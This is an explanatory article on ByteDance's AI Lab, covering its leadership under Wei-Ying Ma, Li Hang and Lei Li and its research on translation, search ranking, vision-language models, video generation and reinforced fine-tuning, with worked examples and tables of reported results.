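# ByteDance's AI Lab under Wei-Ying Ma, Li Hang and Lei Li

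## What was ByteDance's AI Lab, and who led it?

ByteDance's AI Lab, set up in 2016, was the research laboratory of the Chinese internet company behind the news app Toutiao and the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok. Its staff worked on machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse, translate and produce human language. Wei-Ying Ma headed the lab until 2020 and Li Hang until 2025. Lei Li, who describes himself as its founding director, led language research and several other groups there until 2021. Ma and Li Hang went on to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (Tsinghua AIR), in Beijing.

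The AI Lab was absorbed in stages between 2023 and 2025 into Seed, the research organisation that ByteDance founded in 2023 to build foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). Seed's models power the company's Doubao chatbot. Much of Seed's work concerns large language models, which are neural networks that learn to answer, write and reason by predicting the next token (a unit of text, often a piece of a word) in very large amounts of text. When the AI Lab opened, ByteDance had more immediate uses for language research.

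### Why a news app wanted a laboratory

Zhang Yiming, a former Microsoft engineer, founded ByteDance in 2012 (Barrett, 2020, *A.I. in China*). Its flagship was Toutiao (in full Jinri Toutiao, "Today's Headlines"), an app that chooses a different stream of articles and videos for each user. By late 2017, about 120 million people opened it every day. Hariharan (2017), who had invested in the company, noted that Toutiao, unusually, had no record of users' friends or purchases and did not ask them what they liked. The software had to infer their interests from what they did in the app.

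In a talk that appeared in Synced's *AI in News Reporting* (2017), Lei Li divided Toutiao's business into three tasks: producing good content, sending it to the people who would want it, and getting them to discuss it afterwards. A recommendation algorithm handles only the second. The other two need software that can write and converse, and Lei Li spent the talk on those, covering a chatbot, a question-answering system and a program that wrote sports reports.

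Ma gave a similar picture in December 2017, in his first briefing to foreign journalists as head of the lab. TechNode (2017) reported that users uploaded 20 million items a day. Liu Zhen, a ByteDance senior vice-president, said machines moderated 90% of them, leaving two million for human reviewers. Algorithms also offered authors four headlines and tested which worked best, but only once an article began to attract readers, because doing this for every article would have taken too much computing power. The app also used location. If a user living in the United States turned up somewhere in China at Chinese New Year, the software treated the place as the user's likely hometown and kept sending news from there after the user had flown back.

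The lab took an odder approach to fake news, building one program that wrote false stories using a growing collection of real ones, and a second that learned to detect them. Ma argued that each would force the other to improve. The lab applied the same idea to translation, with one program turning Chinese news into English and another turning the result back into Chinese. This was a variation on neural machine translation, in which a single neural network learns to translate from pairs of sentences in two languages. Ma already knew the method well from his time at Microsoft, where he co-wrote a 2016 paper, *Dual learning for machine translation*, which is listed on Tsinghua AIR's page about him.

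ByteDance intended the lab's research to be used in its products. In a statement about a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, Bytedance (2018) said the lab did both basic research and product development, with lab members sitting beside product teams. In 2020, Song quoted a stronger claim from the lab's website in *ByteDance's top AI scientist resigns amid TikTok's global setbacks*: "We are directly responsible for critical products and services". This arrangement gave researchers data and users on a scale that few universities could match. Presumably it also meant that the company would judge the lab at least partly by what it did for the apps.

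### Three careers

Lei Li arrived first, joining ByteDance in March 2016 and staying until July 2021, according to his CV. Before that, he finished a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in 2011, spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher with Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and joined Baidu's American research arm in October 2014 to work on deep learning and language. He lists his position at ByteDance as "The Founding Director of ByteDance AI Lab" and says he led more than 120 researchers, engineers and interns in NLP, machine learning, robotics and drug discovery. Their best-known products were a translation system and the news-writing program Xiaomingbot.

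Ma was a generation older and came from search. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Santa Barbara in 1997, worked at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, and in 2001 joined Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, where many people who later ran Chinese AI groups had trained. By the time he left, he was an assistant managing director overseeing research groups in web search, language and machine learning. He became a ByteDance vice president and head of the AI Lab in February 2017, a date that Ding (2020), in *ByteDance AI Lab Head to Leave as TikTok Faces Global Headwinds*, took from Ma's LinkedIn profile.

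Li Hang followed that September. He had spent eleven years at the Japanese electronics company NEC, then eleven at Microsoft Research Asia. Since 2012 he had been chief scientist and director of Noah's Ark Lab, the AI laboratory of the telecoms company Huawei. His last day there was 15 September 2017, according to *Director of Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab Resigns to Join Fast-Growing News Aggregator* (Liao, 2017). He was also famous in China as a textbook author, and his introduction to machine learning has sold more than 360,000 copies, according to Tsinghua AIR's page on him. He and Ma had overlapped at Microsoft for more than a decade, and in 2008 they published a paper together on ranking search results.

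By January 2023 Li Hang was ByteDance's Head of Research. In an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023), he said he led teams in NLP, robotics, AI for science and Responsible AI. The lab used the last term for its work on the safety, fairness, privacy and alignment of models (whether they do what people intend).

### Who was "the director"?

Several of these titles conflict. Ma turned a very small group into a large one, but he did not literally found the lab. ByteDance says it was founded in 2016, and Lei Li had been at the company for eleven months when Ma arrived. Ma's profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, nevertheless credits him with "founding the lab".

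Lei Li's title of "founding director" is better supported. In February 2017, the month Ma started, Synced introduced Lei Li as "the chief scientist and the director at Toutiao Lab", using the app's name for the lab. An old profile on DeepAI, a website that lists researchers, describes him more modestly as "Research Scientist and Tech Director at Toutiao AI Lab since 2016". Either way, he was there at the beginning with a director's title, and in a group of about five people, a technical director and a head may have had much the same role. ByteDance's 2018 statement gives only the year of the founding, so his start in March 2016 is the best available clue to the month.

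The accounts from 2021 are harder to reconcile. When Lei Li left that summer, Yicai Global called him the director of the AI Lab and Ma his "predecessor". The China Project's *TikTok brain drain as head of AI lab leaves ByteDance?* said he had been in charge since 2016, which leaves no period when Ma could have led the lab. The headline of Feng's South China Morning Post article, *Brain behind TikTok's AI engine quits to join the University of California*, made the strongest claim, but the article first called him "a director" at the laboratory and only later "the director".

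"A director" is almost certainly right, because "director" was a rank at the AI Lab that reporters writing in English kept mistaking for the top job. In July 2020 EqualOcean, a business news site, checked the lab's website and found Ma listed as the person in charge, with nine people below him at director level, including Li Hang, who was listed first, and Lei Li. Wang Changhu, a computer-vision researcher, also had the title for three years, and when he too left the company, a Pandaily headline called him "Head of Vision Technology and Former Director of AI Lab".

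The description "brain behind TikTok's AI engine" has even less support. TikTok became famous for its recommendation algorithm. Lei Li's CV, in which he readily lists his achievements, includes systems for translation, advertising, search queries, sales support, news writing and the detection of copied videos, but not TikTok's recommendations. EqualOcean described recommendation as the responsibility of ByteDance's Data department, a much larger organisation that included the lab.

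Ma headed the lab from February 2017 to mid-2020. The evidence that Li Hang succeeded him is good, but most of it dates from years later. TechNode's *Bytedance's head of AI to leave amid heightened scrutiny* (2020) noted that ByteDance had named no replacement when Ma's exit became public, and EqualOcean could report only speculation that Li Hang might take over. The clearest statement that he did so in mid-2020 comes from TAIBO's *Li Hang, the head of ByteAI Lab, has officially stepped down* (2025), a repost of an item that relied on unnamed sources. The ACM interviewer said in 2023 that he had "previously served" as director, but the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* described him as both head of research and director of the AI Lab in February 2025. The ACM may have mistaken a promotion for a change of job.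 Neither account has Lei Li leading the lab after 2020.

### How big it was, and where it sat

Sources give three headcounts, which measure different things. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, whose figures Song repeated, counted five researchers in 2016 and 150 by the end of 2018. According to The Org's profile, Ma recruited more than 300 researchers in several countries or cities over his whole time at the company, a total that would include people who had already left. Lei Li's figure of "over 120" covers only his own groups and includes engineers and interns. All three could be true. Only 36Kr's figures give the size of the whole lab at particular dates, and they suggest that it grew thirtyfold in about two years, with nearly all of that growth under Ma.

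The lab's standing inside ByteDance is less clear. TAIBO reported that Ma answered directly to Zhang Yiming, the founder and then chief executive. EqualOcean's July 2020 report places the lab inside the Data department, which ran recommendation, search, advertising and system architecture, and adds that the lab's teams would deal with that department directly after Ma left. Some insiders took this as a sign that the lab had slipped further down the company's technical hierarchy. The two accounts are compatible if the lab began under Zhang and moved later, or if Ma answered to Zhang as a vice president while his teams formally belonged to the Data department. Both rest on anonymous sources, so the details may be unreliable. Still, it is plausible that the lab went from being headed by a vice president to being a set of teams inside a product-technology department, given how closely ByteDance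 had tied the lab to its products from the start.

### Two departures

ByteDance confirmed on 28 July 2020 that Ma was leaving. A spokeswoman told Reuters that the company was "extremely grateful" to him (*ByteDance AI lab head quits as TikTok faces increased scrutiny*, 2020). The company told 36Kr that Ma had decided to teach at Tsinghua out of personal interest and would remain a technical consultant to ByteDance. It gave no reason to Caixin, which asked on the same day.

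Nearly every press report mentioned the resignation and TikTok's troubles in the same headline or paragraph. India had banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps a month before the resignation, and the US government was considering a ban too. Most reports left readers to infer a connection, but EqualOcean quoted an insider who thought the departure "may be related to AI engineering problems" and to TikTok's difficulties in North America.

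A single anonymous source saying "may" is weak evidence, and Ma did not run TikTok's American business. His move to Tsinghua also fits the company's explanation. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, was just setting up Tsinghua AIR, and Pandaily's *ByteDance's AI Head Wei-Ying Ma Leaves Company for Tsinghua Amid US Crisis* reported that Ma would co-found it with Zhang and Zhao Feng, a former chief technology officer of the appliance maker Haier. All three had worked at Microsoft Research Asia. Still, Ma could have been both drawn to the new institute and tired of his old job. If the lab was losing rank inside ByteDance, that would be a more natural reason to leave than a ban in India.

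Ma is still at Tsinghua AIR, as chief scientist and chair professor. His group builds generative models for biology, chemistry, energy and materials. His 2026 papers include one on predicting material properties and another on generating protein structures quickly.

Lei Li left a year after Ma. On 1 August 2021 he tweeted that he was "excited to join" the computer science department at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where Ma had taken his doctorate. He started as an assistant professor, although some reports said associate professor. Beyond the tweet, he seems to have given no public explanation, and journalists again looked for one. Yicai Global cited a report in The Paper, a Shanghai news site, in which industry insiders said that Chinese companies were pressing their AI laboratories to meet business goals. Alibaba, for example, had made its Damo Academy responsible for its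 own profits and losses. The insiders were describing company laboratories in general, and the report did not cover Lei Li's own reasons for leaving. Their account of the climate is believable, and ByteDance's lab had product duties from the start.

The China Project pointed instead to politics. Zhang Yiming had announced in May that he would step down as chief executive, and Chinese propaganda authorities had just published recommendations for controlling what algorithms spread. The recommendations cannot have prompted the move, since they came out after Lei Li had announced his new post.

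Lei Li has since moved again, to Carnegie Mellon, where he had been a doctoral student. His *Short Bio* lists him as an assistant professor in the university's Language Technologies Institute. He works there on machine translation and drug discovery, both of which he had pursued at ByteDance, and on trustworthy generative AI and language-model agents.

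## What did Lei Li's groups build and discover?

Besides Xiaomingbot and the translation service, Lei Li's groups produced several methods for making translation systems run faster or use less computation. A paper on one of them won a best paper award at NLP's leading conference. Other researchers under him worked on computer vision and drug design.

### Systems that ByteDance put to use

Xiaomingbot wrote about sport. According to Lei Li's CV, it covered 17 leagues and competitions, including the 2016 Rio Olympics and the 2018 football World Cup. The 2020 paper *Xiaomingbot*, by Xu, Cao and colleagues including Lei Li, reports that the bot had more than 600,000 articles and 150,000 followers on social media.

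The writing itself involved little machine learning. The program read a table of match events and turned each row into a sentence, using templates that the team had written by hand. For a goal by Didac of Espanyol, it produced the Chinese for "In the 23rd minute, Espanyol Didac scored a goal." Each type of event had several templates, from which the program picked at random, and a lopsided result could trigger a line about one team overwhelming the other. The team used templates because most neural methods of the time did not reliably get the facts right. This was sensible for match reports, where accuracy matters more than lively prose. But because the program filled in templates, its output of 600,000 articles reflects how many tables it had more than how well it wrote.

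The steps after writing the article relied more on neural networks. One network picked out sentences for a summary. Others translated the text, after training on more than 100 million Chinese-English sentence pairs and 60 million Chinese-Japanese pairs. The team recorded two hours of speech from a woman who spoke only Chinese and used it to make a synthetic voice that could also read the news in English and Japanese. A cartoon presenter moved its lips in time with the voice.

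ByteDance found other uses for Xiaomingbot, including advertisements and appeals for missing people. Lei Li credits Toutiao's missing-person alerts with finding more than 10,000 people between 2016 and 2019. Xiaomingbot wrote announcements for the alerts, but it is hard to know how many of those people would not have been found if humans had written the announcements instead.

VolcTrans, the translation service, operated on a much larger scale. Lei Li says it handled billions of requests a day, covered 114 languages and had more than a billion users. That user count probably includes everyone who used an app that ran VolcTrans, since he puts ByteDance's total at over 1.5 billion, and many of them may never have asked for a translation. He also led work on a system for detecting copied videos, which he says was analysing 20 million videos a day by the end of 2019.

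### VOLT: choosing a vocabulary

*Vocabulary Learning via Optimal Transport for Neural Machine Translation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) asked which tokens a translation system should use, and how many, which most translation researchers settled by habit. It introduced a method called VOLT. The paper won the best paper award at the 2021 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which had 3,350 submissions by Lei Li's count.

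A translation network works with a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary. A list of whole words would lack many rare words, while using single characters would cover every word but make sentences very long. Most systems therefore use pieces of words, which also lets related words such as "happy" and "happier" share a piece. Developers usually find these pieces with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often. They have to choose the number of merges. In 42 papers from 2017 and 2018 at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, the most common choice was 30,000 to 40,000. The only sure way to find a better number was to train a complete system at each size and compare the results.

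A larger vocabulary has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is lower entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is when you know only how common each token is. Text with lower entropy is easier to learn. The cost is that a long list contains many tokens that the network rarely sees in training and so learns badly, and it also makes the network bigger. Jingjing Xu and colleagues defined the entropy of a vocabulary as

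H = −(1/ℓ) × Σ P(j) log P(j)

where P(j) is the share of token j among all the tokens in the training text, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and ℓ is the average length of a token in characters. Dividing by ℓ matters because longer tokens are harder to predict one by one but each covers more text.

They then borrowed the idea of marginal utility from economics, where it means the extra benefit from one more unit of something. Here it is the fall in entropy for each token added. If a vocabulary grows from k tokens to k + m, then

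marginal utility = (H at k tokens − H at k + m tokens) / m

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Tokens | Entropy per token (bits) | Average length (characters) | H | Marginal utility per 1,000 tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.72 | 2.7 | 3.60 | – |
| 6,000 | 10.20 | 3.0 | 3.40 | 0.10 |
| 8,000 | 10.85 | 3.5 | 3.10 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 11.10 | 3.7 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 12,000 | 11.25 | 3.8 | 2.96 | 0.02 |

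H keeps falling as the vocabulary grows, but it falls most steeply between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, so the rule picks 8,000. The rule is based on the steepest fall, not the point where further gains become negligible. If each fall in H were smaller than the last, the rule would always pick the first step on the list, so the result depends on which sizes are listed. The researchers set that range by hand, at 1,000 to 10,000 for translation between two languages and 40,000 to 160,000 for many languages at once.

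Once the size is set, the tokens still have to be chosen, and there are far too many possible vocabularies of any given size to check them all. VOLT uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving material from a set of sources to a set of destinations at the lowest total cost. The sources are the characters in the training text, and the destinations are candidate tokens. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a text contains 60 a's and 40 b's, and that the candidates are "a", "b" and "ab". If "ab" takes 30 of each letter, 30 a's are left for "a" and 10 b's for "b". Sending an a to the token "b" has an infinite cost, which rules it out. VOLT drops any candidate that ends up with almost no characters.

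VOLT first runs BPE, for 100,000 merges in the two-language case, to get a list of candidates ranked by frequency. For each vocabulary size, it takes that many candidates from the top of the list and solves the transport problem with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the shipments until the totals at both ends are correct. It then computes H for each resulting vocabulary and compares neighbouring sizes. This is an approximation, since the exact problem would involve comparing every possible pair of vocabularies, but it doesn't require training a translation system at any step.

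The researchers tested marginal utility as a guide to translation quality on 45 language pairs from translated TED talks. They measured quality with BLEU, a standard automatic score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Marginal utility and BLEU rose together in two-thirds of the pairs, with a typical rank correlation of 0.4, which is fairly weak support for using marginal utility as a guide. Each correlation was also based on only four vocabulary sizes, all of which (20,000 to 140,000) were above the range that VOLT later searched for two-language systems.

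The results on translation itself are better evidence. These are for English to German:

| How the vocabulary was chosen | BLEU | Tokens | Computing time to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary 30,000 merges | 29.3 | 33,600 | none |
| Training a system at each of 12 BPE sizes | 29.9 | 12,600 | 384 GPU hours |
| Marginal utility applied to ordinary BPE lists | 29.7 | 9,700 | 5.4 CPU hours |
| VOLT | 29.8 | 11,600 | 0.5 CPU hours |

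VOLT matched the exhaustive search almost exactly, with a vocabulary about a third of the usual size. Its search took half an hour on an ordinary processor. The 30 GPU hours that the abstract gives as the search time is the time needed to train the one final system. The smaller vocabulary also let the system process 133 sentences a second instead of 101.

VOLT improved translation quality only slightly, and not in every case. From German to English, it scored 32.3, compared with 32.6 for the usual vocabulary. For a single system covering 52 language pairs, it produced a vocabulary of about 110,000 tokens, nearly twice the usual 60,000, and did better on most pairs.

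The table also suggests that optimal transport was not the main reason for the improvement, because applying marginal utility to ordinary BPE lists worked nearly as well. Transport mostly saved a few hours of processor time. Jingjing Xu and colleagues found that VOLT's vocabulary overlapped heavily with a BPE vocabulary of the same size and performed about the same, and they recommended plain BPE at VOLT's size as a good alternative. The most useful finding was probably that the vocabularies customarily used for two-language systems were much too big.

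### The Glancing Transformer: writing every word at once

Another paper from the same ACL meeting dealt with speed. The Transformer, the standard translation network, generates one token at a time, basing each on the ones before it. A "non-autoregressive" system generates all the tokens at once, which is much faster, but it selects each one without reference to the others. If a phrase could become either "thank you very much" or "many thanks", the system may mix them into "many you very thanks". *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2022), a later study that reused the ByteDance method, calls this the multimodality problem. Early systems of this kind scored about 7 BLEU points below the Transformer.

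In *Glancing Transformer for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2020) changed only the training. The network first predicts the whole translation. The training program counts the wrong tokens, then reveals some of the correct answer at random positions. The network then predicts the tokens that are still hidden and learns from this second prediction.

The number of tokens the program reveals depends on how many the network gets wrong. For example, it might reveal four when the network gets eight wrong, and one later in training when the network gets two wrong. The network learns to complete fragments first and whole sentences later, and in actual use it gets none of the answer. On a small German–English dataset, the network scored 24.7 with no tokens revealed during training, 27.1 with the best fixed proportion and 29.6 when the number depended on its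 mistakes.

| System | English to German (BLEU) | German to English (BLEU) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 27.5 | 31.3 | 1× |
| Glancing Transformer | 25.2 | 29.8 | 15.3× |
| Glancing Transformer with reranking | 26.6 | 31.0 | 7.9× |

In reranking, the network writes seven translations of different lengths and an ordinary Transformer picks the best. The abstract reports a speedup of 8 to 15 times and a gap of only 0.25 to 0.9 BLEU points, but the highest speed and the smallest gap come from different versions of the system. The version without reranking is 15 times faster than an ordinary Transformer but loses 1.4 to 2.3 points on these two tests, while the version with reranking nearly matches its quality and is about eight times faster. Both versions learned from translations produced by an ordinary Transformer.

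The following year, ByteDance's translation team entered a system built on the method in the WMT competition. *The Volctrans GLAT System* (2021) describes the entry, which added a second decoder (the part of the network that produces the translation) to help during training.

### First places at WMT 2020

Lei Li claims on his CV to have won first place at the 2020 WMT contest in Chinese–English, German–English, French–German, English–Khmer and English–Pashto, and two more first places in a separate contest for selecting training data. The organisers' rankings support only part of this list. Barrault, Biesialska and colleagues (2020) asked people to score the translations for *Findings of the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT20)*.

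| Direction | Where VolcTrans came | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 1st | Significantly ahead of every other entry |
| German to English | 1st | In a statistical tie with eight others |
| French to German | 1st | Average score of 0.334, against 0.333 for the runner-up |
| Khmer to English | 4th of 7 | |
| English to Khmer | 5th of 8 | One of the eight was a human translation |
| Pashto to English | 4th of 6 | |
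| English to Pashto | 7th of 7 | One of the seven was a human translation |

In the official ranking, which was based on human judgements, VolcTrans won three translation directions, not the five Lei Li counted, and only its win in Chinese to English was clear-cut. He may have been using automatic scores, which the organisers also collected, or counting only the systems that kept to the official training data.

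In that direction, the judges also scored VolcTrans above the human translation that the organisers had included among the entries. Barrault and colleagues warned against reading too much into such comparisons, because human translators differ a lot and matching one of them does not mean matching translators in general.

The winning systems mainly combined techniques that other researchers had already published. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *The Volctrans Machine Translation System for WMT20*, relied heavily on back-translation. They had a system translate large amounts of ordinary text in the target language back into the source language, then used the resulting pairs as extra training material. For most translation directions, they also trained nine networks of different designs on different portions of the text and combined their output. Together, these techniques usually added 3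 to 5 BLEU points. They had less success with Pashto, which has little text to learn from. Training first on several languages raised an early Pashto-to-English score from 10.2 to 13.8, but the same method made translation into Pashto worse.

The evidence for the data-selection claim is stronger. Entrants had to find matching sentences in a messy collection of web documents, and the organisers judged each selection by training a translation system on it. *Volctrans Parallel Corpus Filtering System for WMT 2020* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2020) reports the highest scores of any team for Khmer and Pashto. Their program used the good pairs it found to improve its word-by-word dictionary, then searched the documents again with it. In their development tests, the best selection raised the Khmer score from 7.3 to 10.5 for a system trained from scratch.

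### Images and molecules

The vision researchers simplified how software finds objects in pictures. Many earlier systems drew a box around each object before tracing its outline. SOLO (2020) instead divides the image into a grid, and the cell containing an object's centre predicts both what the object is and which pixels belong to it. Standard detectors examined many thousands of candidate boxes and then threw away the duplicates. Sparse R-CNN (2021) also used boxes, but began with a small fixed set, typically 100, whose starting positions it had learned in training. Wang Changhu, the lab's computer-vision director, co-authored the Sparse R-CNN paper.

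For drug discovery, MARS (2021) searches for molecules that meet several requirements at once, such as acting on the right protein and being possible to make. It starts with a simple molecule and repeatedly adds or removes fragments, usually keeping changes that improve the combined score and sometimes keeping a worse one to avoid getting stuck. A neural network proposes the changes and learns from the program's own successes, so it needs no collection of known good molecules to imitate. The scores came from computer predictions, so a molecule that scores well may still fail in a laboratory.

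### After large language models

In 2022, a year after Lei Li left and shortly before ChatGPT came out, VolcTrans was still a specialised translation system. *The VolcTrans System for WMT22 Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes the lab's entry, a Transformer trained on sentence pairs from public collections, Meta and the lab itself, along with back-translated text.

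General-purpose language models can now translate. They learn most of this skill from ordinary text in many languages, and they can take a whole document into account, change the tone or stick to a list of terms if asked. ByteDance has also moved to language models for translation. In July 2025 Seed released Seed-X, a language model with seven billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) that specialises in translation among 28 languages.

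Large language models have changed the value of the lab's two best-known language papers. VOLT's advice to use a small vocabulary applied to modest systems for two languages, while large language models commonly use 100,000 tokens or more because they have to handle many languages and computer code. The problem that the Glancing Transformer addressed remains, since most language models write one token at a time and their answers are often much longer than a translated sentence.

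## What did Li Hang's teams work on, and how did he see language models?

Li Hang had studied search since his Microsoft years, and one of his first projects at ByteDance was Toutiao's search engine. His teams later matched pictures with text, generated video and trained language models to solve mathematics problems.

### Learning from clicks in Toutiao's search engine

A search engine can learn to rank results from examples of which results suit which queries. Paying people to judge results is slow and expensive, while clicks cost almost nothing to collect. But people click more on results near the top regardless of relevance, which is called position bias. An engine trained on raw clicks therefore tends to preserve its existing order, including its mistakes.

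*Unbiased LambdaMART* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presented a way to estimate this bias and remove it during training. Li Hang and two of his co-authors worked at the AI Lab, and the first author did the work as an intern there. The method builds on LambdaMART, a standard ranking program that learns from pairs of results. In click data, each pair consists of a result the user clicked and one the user did not.

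In an invented example, 1,000 people type the same query and see result A above result B. A suits 400 of them and B suits 600. Everyone looks at A but only half look at B, and people click on every suitable result they look at. A gets 400 clicks and B only 300, although B is the better result.

The method gives each position two ratios. The click ratio is the number of clicks divided by the number of people the result suits, which for B is 300/600, or 0.5. The non-click ratio is the number of people who did not click divided by the number the result does not suit. For B that is 700/400, or 1.75. Both ratios are 1 for A, because everyone looked at it. The program then divides the weight of each pair by the click ratio of the clicked result and the non-click ratio of the other. If whether A suits someone has no bearing on whether B does, the pairs come out like this:

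| What the user did | Searches | Divided by | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked A but not B | 280 | 1 × 1.75 | 160 |
| Clicked B but not A | 180 | 0.5 × 1 | 360 |

Raw clicks favour A by 280 to 180. The corrected weights favour B by 360 to 160, matching the 360 people whom only B suited and the 160 whom only A suited.

A real search engine does not know these ratios, so the program has to estimate them. It sets them all to 1, trains a ranker, and adds up the ranker's loss (a measure of how badly its scores disagree with the clicks) for the pairs at each position. The new ratio for position i is

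ratio = (loss at position i / loss at position 1)^(1/(p + 1))

where p is a setting that softens the correction. If the pairs with a click at position 2 produce half as much loss as those at position 1, the click ratio is 0.5 when p is 0 and about 0.71 when p is 1. The program improves the ranker using the new ratios, estimates them again, and repeats. This is a rough estimate, since a low position may produce little loss partly because its results really are worse.

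Hu and colleagues first tested the method on a Yahoo collection of about 30,000 queries, with results that people had judged for relevance. The collection had no clicks, so they simulated some, using eye-tracking measurements of how people look at search results. On a score from 0 to 1 for the relevance of the top result, a ranker trained on raw clicks got 0.658, the best rival correction 0.685, Unbiased LambdaMART 0.717, and a ranker trained on the human judgements 0.745. Unbiased LambdaMART closed about two-thirds of the gap between raw clicks and human judgements. It also came first when the simulated users read down the page and stopped once they were satisfied.

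The live test at Toutiao is more persuasive, because the clicks came from real users. The team trained one ranker with the correction and one without, on 19.6 million search sessions, and gave each about 1.5 million queries a day for 16 days. With the correction, the share of searches in which the user's first click was on the top result rose by 2.64%, compared with 1.21% for the top three results and 0.80% for the top five. All three relative gains were small but statistically significant. Human assessors compared the two rankers on 100 queries and preferred the corrected one on 21 and the other on 11, a difference that could easily be chance.

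One weakness of the method is that its mathematics treats clicks on different results as independent. *A General Framework for Pairwise Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) generalised the method and got better rankings when looking at one result affected whether people looked at another.

Li Hang told the ACM in 2023 that Toutiao's search engine had used the algorithm. He also described the Dali Smart Lamp, a product for children that ByteDance released in 2020. A pupil could point at an unfamiliar word in a book and ask the lamp what it meant. The NLP team built the lamp's dialogue system.

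### Matching phrases to parts of a picture

In 2021 Zeng Yan, who had just joined the lab from university, worked with Zhang Xinsong and Li Hang on a model that connects text with images. Many earlier systems first ran an object detector, which could find a man and a street but had trouble representing the relation between them in "man crossing the street". Others matched a caption with the whole picture and missed the details.

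*Multi-Grained Vision Language Pre-Training* (Zeng, Zhang and Li Hang, 2021) describes X-VLM, a model trained on text at several levels of detail. A caption described the whole picture, a phrase such as "man wearing backpack" described a region, and a label such as "backpack" described an object. X-VLM divides a picture into small square patches and represents a region by the patches it covers. In training, it had to draw a box around whatever a phrase described, pick the right text for a region from several options, and fill in missing words using the region.

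This table gives results on MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Each score is the percentage of cases in which the model's top-ranked answer was right.

| Model | Training images | Finding a caption for a picture | Finding the picture for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLM | 4 million | 80.4 | 63.1 |
| X-VLM | 16 million | 81.2 | 63.4 |
| ALBEF | 14 million | 77.6 | 60.7 |
| ALIGN | 1.8 billion | 77.0 | 59.9 |
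| VinVL | 5.6 million | 75.4 | 58.8 |

X-VLM beat ALIGN with less than half as many parameters and a tiny fraction of the images. The two results are not fully comparable, because ALIGN processes images and text separately, while X-VLM picks its most promising candidates and then examines image and text together. X-VLM also scored 1.5 points higher than VinVL at answering questions about images, and ran about ten times faster because it needed no object detector.

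The detailed labels seem to explain much of the improvement, though only about 210,000 of the 4 million images had them. When Zeng and colleagues removed the region phrases, object labels and box-drawing task in a shorter training run, the caption score fell from 78.8 to 74.5. Quadrupling the number of images added less than a point.

### Video from a first and a last frame

By 2023 Zeng Yan and Li Hang had turned to video generation. Programs that generated video from text alone often produced attractive clips in which very little moved. *Make Pixels Dance* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduced PixelDance, which takes a text description, an image for the first frame and, optionally, one for the last. The images show what the scene looks like, so training can focus on how things move.

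PixelDance is a diffusion model, which makes a video by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. It follows the first frame closely but uses the last frame as a rough guide, since users may have only a sketch of how they want a clip to end. In training, the researchers picked the "last" frame at random from the final three, added noise to it, and left it out a quarter of the time. When generating a video, the model uses the last frame only in the early steps, so that the clip does not jump to the user's image.

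The team measured quality with Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos; lower scores are better. On the MSR-VTT dataset, PixelDance scored 381, against 550 for the best earlier system with a reported score. On UCF-101, which covers 101 kinds of human action, it scored 243, against 325. The earlier systems received only text, so the researchers used Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator, to generate PixelDance's first frames. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to Stable Diffusion.

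A comparison of versions that the team trained itself is more informative:

| What the model received in training | FVD on UCF-101 |
|---|---|
| Text | 451 |
| Text and first frame | 339 |
| Text, first frame and last frame | 243 |

None of these versions received a last frame during the test. Training with last frames apparently taught the model more about movement, which helped even when none was provided.

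Each clip was only 16 frames long, but PixelDance could use the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. Using this technique and human direction, the team made a three-minute video with a continuous story and a consistent main character.

The paper lists its authors' affiliation as "ByteDance Research", while the X-VLM paper names the AI Lab. Li Hang was Head of Research by then, so the newer label probably covered all his teams, including those in the lab. Leiphone's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？* (2026), a Chinese article about Zeng Yan and Seed, attributes PixelDance to the AI Lab and counts it among the foundations of ByteDance's later video models.

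### Rewarding correct answers

The same label appears on a paper about mathematics that anticipated a major change in how developers train language models. Developers usually taught models to solve problems through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. The training data normally has just one solution for each problem, even when many good ones exist.

In *ReFT*, short for Reinforced Fine-Tuning, Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the model find its own solutions. The model first has a brief warm-up on worked solutions, usually two passes through the data. It then trains by reinforcement learning, writing solutions and receiving rewards based on whether a program finds that the final answer matches the correct one. In one problem, the model has to calculate how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. A solution ending in 10 gets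 a reward of 1, one ending in any other number gets 0.1, and one with no number gets nothing. Training makes the steps in successful solutions more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point, and accuracy fell to zero when the researchers removed it.

They tested ReFT on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using CodeLLAMA, a model with seven billion parameters. The model wrote its solutions either in ordinary language or as short programs.

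| Training method | Solutions in words (% correct) | Solutions as programs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.6 | 63.7 |
| Also imitating its own correct solutions | 45.1 | 68.0 |
| ReFT | 53.3 | 75.3 |

All three methods used the same training questions. Adding the model's own correct solutions to the training data helped much less than ReFT, which suggests that with ReFT the model also learned from its mistakes. But ReFT needed 300 passes through the data, compared with 40 for supervised fine-tuning.

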